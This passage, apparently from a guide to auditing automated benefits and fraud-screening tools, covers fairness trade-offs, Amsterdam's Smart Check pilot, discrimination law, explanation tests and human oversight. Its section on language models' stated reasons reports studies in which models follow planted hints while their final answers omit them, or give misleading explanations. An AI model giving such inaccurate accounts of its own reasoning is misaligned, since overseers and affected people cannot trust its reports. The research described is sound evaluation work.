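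A supplier could not produce these versions by moving the threshold alone, because that would also change detection. For equal precision, the supplier would need a model that separates faulty from correct applications slightly better in group A and much worse in group B, which few people would ask for if it were described that way.

Chouldechova also shows how unequal error rates lead to unequal harm. Among people who have done nothing wrong, the gap in average penalty between two groups equals the penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If each flag delays a payment by 15 working days, the equal-precision version delays payments to correct applicants by an average of 1.2 days in group A and 2.75 in group B.

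Chouldechova's paper responded to a dispute about COMPAS, the American tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica journalists had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk (45% versus 23%, according to the 2016 version of the paper). Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and with those base rates, roughly equal precision requires unequal error rates.

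### The impossibility theorem and its critics

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, without any threshold. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30%, about 30% have the problem.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the problem have the same average score in both groups.
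- Balance for the positive class: people with the problem have the same average score in both groups.

Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to p, the share of people with the problem. Let x be the average score of people with the problem and y that of people without it. Then p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which means y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). The balance conditions require the same x and y in both groups, but for the benefits tool the right-hand side is 1/9 for group A and 1/4 for group B. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. With perfect prediction, x is 1 and y is 0, so the original equation holds for any p. The theorem also applies to scores that a person assigns.

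However, *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) shows that many models come close to both equal precision and equal error rates if small gaps between groups are acceptable, even when base rates differ moderately. This is consistent with the approximate version of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, which in such cases rules out only gaps that shrink towards zero.

For the invented tool, the margin would have to be fairly wide. With detection still at 60% and 880 wrong flags, a compromise gives groups A and B false positive rates of 8.8% and 15.4%, and precision of 43% and 49%. Both gaps are under seven percentage points, but a correct application from group B is 75% more likely to be flagged than one from group A.

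Other critics doubt that every measure captures something important. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden imagines people in two rooms who each receive a coin, and a system that predicts whether each coin will land heads. If the system uses only each coin's true chance of heads, it seems to treat everyone fairly. Yet its error rates can differ between the rooms simply because one has more coins weighted towards heads. Hedden concludes that most statistical criteria are not necessary for fairness. A reply on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website accepts this for some systems but argues that it doesn't apply to most of those in use today.

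The reply is convincing for the benefits tool because the tool has no access to the true probabilities. It is trained on files that caseworkers have checked, and they may have checked some people's files more thoroughly than others'. Unequal error rates are at least a reason to investigate whether they did.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker form of calibration, called Spanning, that keeps some of calibration's useful properties and is compatible with equalised odds. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), by contrast, extends the earlier impossibility results to finite checklists of criteria. It also shows that when base rates differ, removing all information about group membership, both overall and within each outcome class, removes everything useful for prediction.

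Making error rates equal between groups can also help nobody. A city could close the gap between 8.1% and 18.3% by wrongly flagging more people in group A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates comparative complaints, about how one group fares relative to another, from complaints that need no comparison. A household that goes without money because of a wrong flag has a complaint regardless of how anyone else is treated.

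*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) treats the theorem as a reason to change the method, moving from formal to "substantive" fairness. In the benefits office, that could mean asking why group B makes twice as many errors, and why a flag has to stop the payment. If the office kept paying while it checked, a wrong flag would do a household little harm, and the choice between the three versions would matter much less. This seems the most useful of the replies for an analyst because it suggests a way to address the conflict.

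### FMEA-AI: rating failures by group

*FMEA-AI* (Li and Chignell, 2022) extends FMEA by having the analyst identify the user groups and consider fairness when rating the likelihood and severity of each failure mode. This gives a company more usable information than an impact assessment that assigns one risk level to a whole system.

They define fairness as the proportional satisfaction of claims, which means that each person with a claim to something should receive it in proportion to the strength of that claim. Applicants who fill in the form correctly have an equally strong claim to be paid on time in both groups. The original tool leaves the payments of 90% of these applicants alone in each group, so it satisfies their claims equally. The equal-precision version leaves alone the payments of 91.9% of them in group A but only 81.7% in group B.

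Rating each group separately can also reveal a difference in risk even when error rates are equal. Suppose households in group B have less savings than those in group A. The analyst might rate the severity of a wrongly stopped payment as 6 for group A and 8 for group B, with an occurrence of 5 for both. Multiplying severity by occurrence gives 30 for group A and 40 for group B.

The analyst still has to decide what people have a claim to, even though Li and Chignell call their definition objective. Someone might say that applicants have a claim not to face a check without good grounds. By that standard, the original tool is unfair to group A, because only 40% of its flags in that group are correct. The disagreement between equalised odds and predictive parity remains, but framing it in terms of claims lets a caseworker or a councillor join in.

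### Smart Check: design and first tests

Amsterdam tried to build a fair version of almost exactly this tool. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article, is the main source for the history here, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* provides most of the figures. The reporters had access to the model, and the city ran the reporters' tests on its own data.

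Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a scandal over childcare benefits became public. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, with the help of a risk-profiling algorithm. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of welfare applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

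The model was an "explainable boosting machine", a type whose predictions people can trace back to individual inputs. It used 15 inputs, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee there checked whether the case deserved an investigation and another carried it out. A third person, in the income department, made the decision.

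The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the benefits population. The city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

The city measured fairness by the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The first model failed on that measure, but a different measure would have reversed the finding.

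| Measure, first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged applicants | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city's measure can hide a high rate of wrong flags among correct applicants when a group has more real errors, because that group has fewer correct applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged on the city's measure, but 70% more likely on the false positive rate. Even if the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.70%, about 34% of the non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating would have been flagged, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones.

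The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its caseworkers for bias as well. They showed the opposite biases, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

### Reweighting, the pilot and the decision to stop

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave cases that deserved investigation more weight if the person had a Western nationality and less weight otherwise, and did the reverse for cases that did not deserve investigation. This weakened the link between nationality and errors in the training data, so the retrained model relied less on that link. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost equal shares of wrong flags.

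The correction had side effects. The developers did nothing about other differences, and the gap between parents and people without children grew. The share of flags that were wrong also came to differ more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports describes this as a mathematical certainty, saying that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

That goes further than the theorems, which show only that the measures can't all be equal across groups at once. A bad enough tool can still improve on every measure. If a bug made the invented tool flag 40% of group B's correct applications, halving that rate would reduce the gap in false positive rates from 30 points to 10 and the gap in precision from 13 to 3.

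The city then let the model screen nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, although the city wanted it to flag fewer, and was hardly better at finding cases that deserved investigation.

The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, which suggests that a correction that works on past data may not work on new applicants. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may be due to chance because there were so few applications in each group.

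The project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year to improve it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

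Amsterdam deserves credit for publishing its tests and stopping when they failed. But it went back to caseworkers its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision".

### Whether the tool should exist

Smart Check drew objections before anyone tested it for bias. From autumn 2021, the city consulted its Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. In response to their comments, the city reduced the number of inputs and dropped age. The Participation Council still asked the city in March 2022 to end the experiment, which it considered an intrusion on fundamental rights. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone was disproportionate. The city carried on, and the elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month planned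 for its launch.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also thought that no adjustment could fix the idea. He warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in certain postcodes. He questioned whether a city may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

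Berkers and Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, point out that many of these worries apply to caseworkers too, and Chen asks why AI should meet a higher standard than people. It's a fair question, and an analyst should always measure the existing process before condemning its replacement. From the comparison, the city can learn which way of selecting people for investigation is less biased, but not how many people it should investigate or whether the money would do more good spent on help with the form.

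Who answers such questions also matters. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports on surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Benefit recipients were more sceptical than other people of AI decisions on welfare, even when the AI would be faster. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A council without benefit recipients could easily make the same mistake. In 2026, a Dutch state commission found that authorities often present profiling as a technical choice, without an explicit democratic decision on whether to use it.

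### Fairness in discrimination law

Whether a tool has equal false positive rates across groups does not determine whether it is lawful. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) observe in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the Act contains no fairness metric that would settle the matter. Under Dutch and European equality law, unequal treatment is direct if a decision depends on a protected characteristic such as nationality, and indirect if an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Indirect unequal treatment is lawful if it has an objective justification.

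Dutch law limits the technical remedies for unequal selection. A supplier could equalise selection in the invented tool by giving each group its own threshold, but group membership would then be an explicit factor in the decision. The law allows that only in a few exceptional cases, such as measures to reduce existing disadvantages of women or ethnic minorities.

Weerts considers that measures comparing people in similar circumstances most closely match the legal test for indirect discrimination. An employer who invites more men than women to interviews might compare only applicants with equal experience. Someone still has to decide whether experience is a legitimate explanation and which people belong in the comparison. If fraud checks target small businesses in one industry, the relevant population is the owners in that industry, not the whole country.

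A judge may also see a disadvantage where a statistician sees none. According to Weerts, being selected for a check counts as a disadvantage even if no penalty follows, and a higher average score can count as one even if it stays below the threshold.

No fixed percentage determines whether a difference is too large. Computer scientists often borrow the American four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. The rule has no legal force in the Netherlands, and even in the United States it isn't enough to prove or disprove discrimination. For the invented tool, the result would also depend on which rate is compared. Group A's rate of being flagged is 75% of group B's, which fails the rule, but group B's rate of not being flagged is 94% of group A's, which passes.

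If group B has legal protection, the city would have to justify flagging 20% of its applications and 15% of group A's.

| Part of the justification | What the city could say | What a judge could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate aim | It has to pay benefits correctly | Is the aim to find fraud or honest mistakes? |
| Suitability | 45% of flagged applications contain an error, compared with 12% of all applications | Did caseworkers look equally hard for errors in both groups? |
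| Necessity | Random checks would find far fewer errors | Would a simpler form prevent many of them? |
| Proportionality | The checks find 720 errors a year | Do they justify stopping 880 payments to people who made none? |

Weerts notes that a less discriminatory alternative can count as reasonable even if it is slightly more expensive or less effective. The reason for group B's higher error rate therefore matters legally. If many of its members are not native speakers and misunderstand a question about rent, the city can't rely only on the 20% base rate and the equal error rates, and it may have to rewrite the question.

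Testing itself raises a legal problem because data on ethnicity or religion has special protection. Dutch public bodies can sometimes work with Statistics Netherlands, or use a tool from the government's economic research bureau that lets a third party run the comparison without giving those bodies the sensitive data. Several professionals Weerts interviewed said that the final weighing of interests should not be left to them, and had the impression that developers sometimes bear too much responsibility for it. The *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a summary of her study with practical guidance, recommends cooperation between disciplines. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she suggests that the money might be better spent on preventing fraud than on an algorithm that needs so many experts.

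A failure statement can still include a number, as long as exceeding it leads to a judgement about the reasons:

*The arrangement fails if, in any year, the tool flags correct applications from a legally protected group at a rate more than two percentage points above that for other applicants, according to a random sample of all applications, and the city has no justification that the equality body accepts.*

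The two-point threshold is invented, and a smaller difference could still be unlawful. An applicant who suspects discrimination must therefore be able to bring a case even when the tool has passed.

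## Transparency failures

When a benefits office stops a household's payment after software flags its form, the office's explanation can fail in three ways. It might not mention the software, it might give a reason unrelated to the flag, or it might give the real reason in words the household can't understand. An office can avoid one of these failures and still commit another, so each needs its own test.

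| Failure mode | Example from the benefits office | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | The letter mentions "a routine check" and leaves out the tool | Inspect every notice, then ask applicants what they understood |
| False explanation | The letter gives the rent as the reason, but the score came from a change of address | Change the stated reason and watch the score |
| Useless explanation | The letter gives "housing costs" as the reason, and the applicant can't tell which figure is wrong | Plant a mistake and see whether applicants find and contest it |

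Kowald and colleagues similarly separate tests of whether an explanation is correct, which need no users, from tests of whether it is useful, in which people carry out a realistic or simplified task. They also note that researchers have not yet agreed on a definition of transparency.

### Three tests of one letter

For the **disclosure check**, the tester lists every point where applicants deal with the office, such as the two forms, the letters and the phone line. The tester then checks whether each one states plainly that software scores the application and that a high score stops the payment. The tool scores all 10,000 applications, so a sentence in the letters to flagged applicants would not reach the other 8,400. Next, the tester shows the form to 50 volunteers and asks whether a person or a program decides which applications to check. If only 12 answer correctly, the disclosure fails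 to inform most people.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to tell people about decisions that software alone makes about them, if the effects are legal or similarly significant. The flag stops a benefit payment before any caseworker opens the file, even if a caseworker later decides the claim. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read "decision" broadly in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when accepting or refusing a customer. The stopped payment looks like such a decision, although a court would still have to judge whether the effect of a few weeks without benefits is significant enough.

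*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a working definition for the **fidelity test**. Someone inserts a factor into the input, and the explanation is faithful if it mentions the factor when the factor changed the decision and omits it otherwise. An explanation can therefore fail by omitting a factor that changed the decision or by citing one that didn't.

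Suppose the office gives the rent as the reason in 200 letters. The tester replaces each rent with a typical one for the household's size and district, and scores the applications again. As a control, the tester restores the rents and replaces each income with a typical one instead. The results here are invented.

| Change | Flag disappears | Flag stays but the score falls clearly | Score hardly moves |
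|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rent | 120 | 50 | 30 |
| Typical income | 30 | 40 | 130 |

In 30 files, the stated reason was false. In another 50, the rent contributed to the flag, but the rest of the form was enough to trigger it, so the letter was incomplete. The tester needed the control to rule out the possibility that any change towards the average lowers the score. To find omitted influences, the tester changes the fields that the letter doesn't mention, one at a time and then in pairs.

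The office might instead write, "If your rent had been below 900 euros, we would not have stopped your payment." This counterfactual explanation is easier to check. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a faithful counterfactual should cross the model's decision boundary. If the explanation is faithful, the flag must disappear when the tester enters a rent of 899 euros.

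The **task test** catches letters that are true but don't help the applicant. In the case of the household that left the rent blank on a paper form, the import routine stored the rent as 9,999 euros. The office writes that it stopped the payment "because of your housing costs". The letter passes the fidelity test, since the stored rent did raise the score. But the applicant never stated a rent and can't know what the database contains. "We have recorded your monthly rent as 9,999 euros" would let most people spot the mistake at once.

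The tester gives volunteers an invented application with this mistake in it. One group receives the old wording, another the new wording, and a third a letter with no reason at all, to show how many would have found the mistake anyway. A few files should contain no mistake, because a letter that leads everyone to object isn't informative either. The failure statement might be:

*The arrangement fails if fewer than 80 of 100 people who have claimed benefits themselves, given an invented file with one planted mistake and the office's standard letter, name the mistake in a written challenge within an hour, according to the challenges they write and in the judgement of the ombudsman.*

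The choice of volunteers matters as much as the limit of 80, because a group of law students would probably pass even if the letter were much worse.

### When explanation methods disagree

Nobody can read the reason in the office's letter directly off a complex model, so suppliers often use a **post hoc** method, which analyses a finished model from the outside. LIME makes many small changes to one application, records the resulting scores and fits a simple linear formula to them. SHAP divides the score among the fields of the form according to how much each contributes. Both produce a ranking of fields.

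Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 routinely applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 often found that the results disagreed. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

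Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four data sets and also found frequent disagreement. Their simplest measure is the share of top-ranked fields that two methods have in common. If LIME's top five for a benefit application are rent, income, savings, household size and a recent move, and SHAP's are rent, savings, number of children, earlier claims and age of the form, the methods share two of five, an agreement of 0.4. The researchers also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

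The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because a slope in a linear formula and a share of a score are different quantities. But an office that prints "the main reason" in a letter has to choose between them, and the applicant will never hear that the other method gave a different answer. There are also reasons to distrust either method on its own. Kowald and colleagues warn that correlated inputs can produce misleading rankings, as they might here if large households pay higher rents. Krishna and colleagues summarise earlier research that found LIME and SHAP unstable and open to manipulation that makes a biased model look fair. The fidelity test is a better basis for choosing than habit, because the tester can change the field that each method ranks first and see which change removes the flag.

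### Language models' stated reasons

A language model can give a fluent reason for any decision it makes. Experiments are needed to tell whether that reason affected the decision, and recent studies have found mixed results.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in a written hint. Another language model, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% when the answer supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but 35.5% when it was supposedly the model's own earlier answer.

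An applicant would usually see only the final answer, which was less likely than the reasoning text to mention the hint. In a cruder count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If an office used such a model and sent out only its final answer, the letter could omit what influenced the decision even though the reasoning text on file mentioned it.

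The exact rates are uncertain. A second way of judging the same cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. Young also asked each question without a hint only once. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises relying on single runs, because a model can give different answers and explanations to an identical prompt. Young used settings that reduce this randomness, but some of the switches may still have happened by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to report.

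*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) comes closer to the test of the benefits letter. A model chooses among short profiles and names a fact that a rejected profile lacks. Rastogi then adds a sentence stating that fact to the profile and asks the model to choose again. In one example, a model said it rejected a film because the profile did not mention the director's death. After Rastogi added a date of death, the model chose that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

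Across 387 such items and three small models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did. Among items where only one of the two changed the choice, it was the missing fact 3.57 times as often, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.54 to 8.26. Rastogi found no clear effect with three other models, or with the original three when they had six profiles to choose from. The strongest result was unrelated to the models' reasons: with six profiles, the same irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often in the profile the model had criticised than in one it had not mentioned. A tester who left out the controls could have mistaken this result for evidence of honest reasons.

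Some false reasons can be detected without an experiment. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the fact the model listed as missing was in the profile. The benefits office could catch the same error by comparing each letter with the form. Rastogi's checks also found a fault in the measuring software, which had recorded the rejected option as the chosen one in 17.1% of the responses it could assess. If uncorrected, this fault would have raised the number of significant results from four to six.

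The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models tasks such as judging whether a patient has heart disease, and asked other models to predict the answer for a patient who differed in one or two features. The predictors guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

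gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of every 30 errors, a gain of 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, so they contained information about the models' behaviour. Explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer produced gains only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as a sign of self-knowledge. The difference is also small enough that an outsider could have produced most of the gain with a plausible guess.

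Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve. Newer models have replaced the commercial ones in the study, so an office would have to run the test on the model it uses. Even then, as Mayne and colleagues say, an average can't show that a particular explanation is reliable.

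Pan and colleagues count unsound or unfaithful reasoning as a failure even when the final answer is correct. This is the right standard for a benefits letter because if a household's form contains an error but the office gives the wrong reason for stopping payment, the household may correct the wrong field and have its payment stopped again.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels

IEEE 7001-2021 is an attempt to make transparency testable without settling all these questions. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published the standard in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft, which rates a system's transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The published standard keeps five levels for each group, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make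 Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

The table shows the draft's levels for users, in a shortened version for robots, with possible equivalents for the benefits tool.

| Level | Requirement for a robot | Equivalent for the benefits tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A guide to when the tool flags an application |
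| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | An online demonstration with invented applications |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A button that shows the reason for a flag |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | A page that shows how a different rent would change the result |
| 5 | Not defined | Not defined |

An assessor only has to decide whether each feature is demonstrably present. Two assessors will usually agree on that, but they are less likely to agree on whether the system is transparent. Designers can also use the levels to specify transparency in advance. In one of the paper's worked examples, the fictional maker of a hospital cleaning robot has to justify leaving out the higher levels as well as including the lower ones.

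The drawback of this simplicity is that a feature's presence is weak evidence of its quality. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest and relevant to the causes of a decision, but the levels measure neither honesty nor relevance. A "why" button that displays SHAP's top field would meet level 3 even if changing that field had no effect on the score. The levels also don't specify how many users must understand the answer. Winfield and colleagues themselves ask when transparency might lead to over-confidence, and cite a study in which explanation tools made people too confident in a model.

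Benefit applicants also fit poorly into the five groups. The caseworker is the tool's user, so the applicant counts as a member of the general public. Winfield and colleagues describe requirements for that group that a system identify itself as a machine, give warnings and provide information about the data it records. An office could meet these requirements and give its caseworkers an excellent "why" button without ever telling an applicant the reason for a flag.

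A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a bare claim of compliance misleading and want the level reported for every group. Under the standard, an ethical risk assessment determines which level is adequate.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Providing an explanation is not always enough to satisfy the law. In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. When she asked how the rating was produced, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed to her suggested very good credit.

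An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company owed her meaningful information about the logic involved, or at least a better reason for withholding it. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided the company had already done enough. She challenged the city's decision in a Viennese court, which appointed an expert. The expert wanted the company to hand over the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, the intervals within which different data received the same value, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

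In February 2025, the CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let her contest the decision. The CJEU suggested that the Viennese court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result. If the company's real assessment differed from the one it had disclosed, the company must explain the difference.

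Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A national law can't contain a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

The words "actually applied" make fidelity a legal requirement, but the CJEU didn't say how to check it. This customer had reason to suspect a problem, because a very good score is inconsistent with a refusal. A benefit applicant who received a plausible but false letter would have no such warning, and couldn't run the fidelity test without access to the tool. Someone with access has to run it, and the data protection authority is an obvious candidate.

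### When publishing more informs people less

The CJEU expressly held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's list would have helped another expert verify the score, but it would not have helped the customer identify what to dispute.

Suppose the benefits office sends each flagged applicant the model's documentation, all its weights and a 40-page risk assessment. The package is accurate and includes the recorded rent of 9,999 euros, but an applicant with a deadline and no training in statistics is less likely to find that figure there than in a three-sentence letter. The office could still cite the package as proof of its openness. Kowald and colleagues describe the difficulty as giving people enough information to understand without oversimplifying or overwhelming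 them, and add that different readers need different amounts of detail.

The office should still publish the documentation, because journalists and researchers need it, and the outside tests of Amsterdam's Smart Check depended on access to the model. But it should not count the documentation as an explanation to the applicant. To find out whether sending it with the letter does harm, the tester can repeat the task test with two groups, giving one the short letter alone and the other the short letter with the full documentation. If fewer people in the second group find the planted mistake, the extra pages have made the decision harder to contest.

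More detail can also help people who want to cheat. A published formula would let any applicant work out which rent to state to avoid a flag. The sentence about a rent below 900 euros also reveals something, but only to someone whose documents a caseworker is about to check. That sentence may be the most useful one in the letter for an honest household whose payment has been stopped, so the office should accept the risk.

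## Human oversight failures

The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 means those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine), override a result and stop the system. An amending regulation has postponed these duties for many high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

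In the invented benefits office, a caseworker already checks every flagged application, but only after the flag has stopped the payment. Suppose the city adds a quick review before the payment stops. A reviewer looks at the application on a screen and can overturn the flag so that the payment continues. Otherwise, the payment stops and the caseworker does the full check. The review seems to protect the 880 households a year that are flagged despite having made no error.

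### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks sufficiently. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. By this definition, an office that trains its reviewers and logs every decision is still not providing effective oversight if as many households lose their payments as before.

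Monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseers notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene effectively, they must be able and willing to act, and the action must be feasible at the time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) lists similar conditions: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge, control over one's own actions, and fitting intentions. The quick review uses six conditions based on these ideas.

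| Condition | How it can fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The screen shows a rent of 9,999 euros but not the paper form with the blank field | Ask reviewers to find out what the applicant wrote |
| Competence | A new reviewer doesn't know what the code 9999 means | Set known cases without a time limit |
| Time | Sixty flags arrive in one afternoon | Compare decisions on busy and quiet days |
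| Authority | Overturning a flag requires the manager's signature | Have a reviewer overturn one alone |
| Motive | The office reprimands reviewers for errors they let through, but never for payments they stop | Read the targets and ask what happened after past mistakes |
| Effect | The payment system ignores the reviewer's decision | Follow an overturned flag through to the bank transfer |

The reviewer saves a household's payment only if all six conditions hold. If each condition independently held for 90% of flags, all six would hold for only 53%.

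A reviewer who sees one application at a time can't notice that flags have doubled since the last model update, or that most of them concern one group. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many results together and can have the system changed. A third kind, compliance oversight, enforces rules and contracts. They also offer a template for documenting who does what. When they applied it to a hiring process, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template is useful for finding such gaps, but nobody has yet shown that organizations that fill it in cause less harm.

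### Four patterns of failed review

**Over-reliance** is the best-known pattern. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. People follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, or they miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI system's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, regardless of their experience. The benefits office's procedure builds in the second kind of error, because nobody reviews the 480 faulty applications that the tool doesn't flag.

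**Needless overriding** means rejecting correct advice. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

In a **late intervention**, the overseer makes the right decision too late to prevent the harm. This happens in the office's full check once the queue has reached 300 files, because a caseworker then releases a wrongly stopped payment only after ten weeks. A test of accuracy would count her decision as correct, so the tester also has to compare the date of each decision with the date the rent was due.

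**Review in name only** leaves the overseer unable to change anything. Sterz and colleagues speak of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. In 2020, the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Lacking power may also affect how overseers do the job. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had such a choice.

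### Why counting reviewers and overrides fails

An auditor who asks whether an office has a reviewer learns only whether the job exists. Of the 41 policies that Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. If such a rule is read literally, an office could satisfy it by having an employee approve every flag the system raises.

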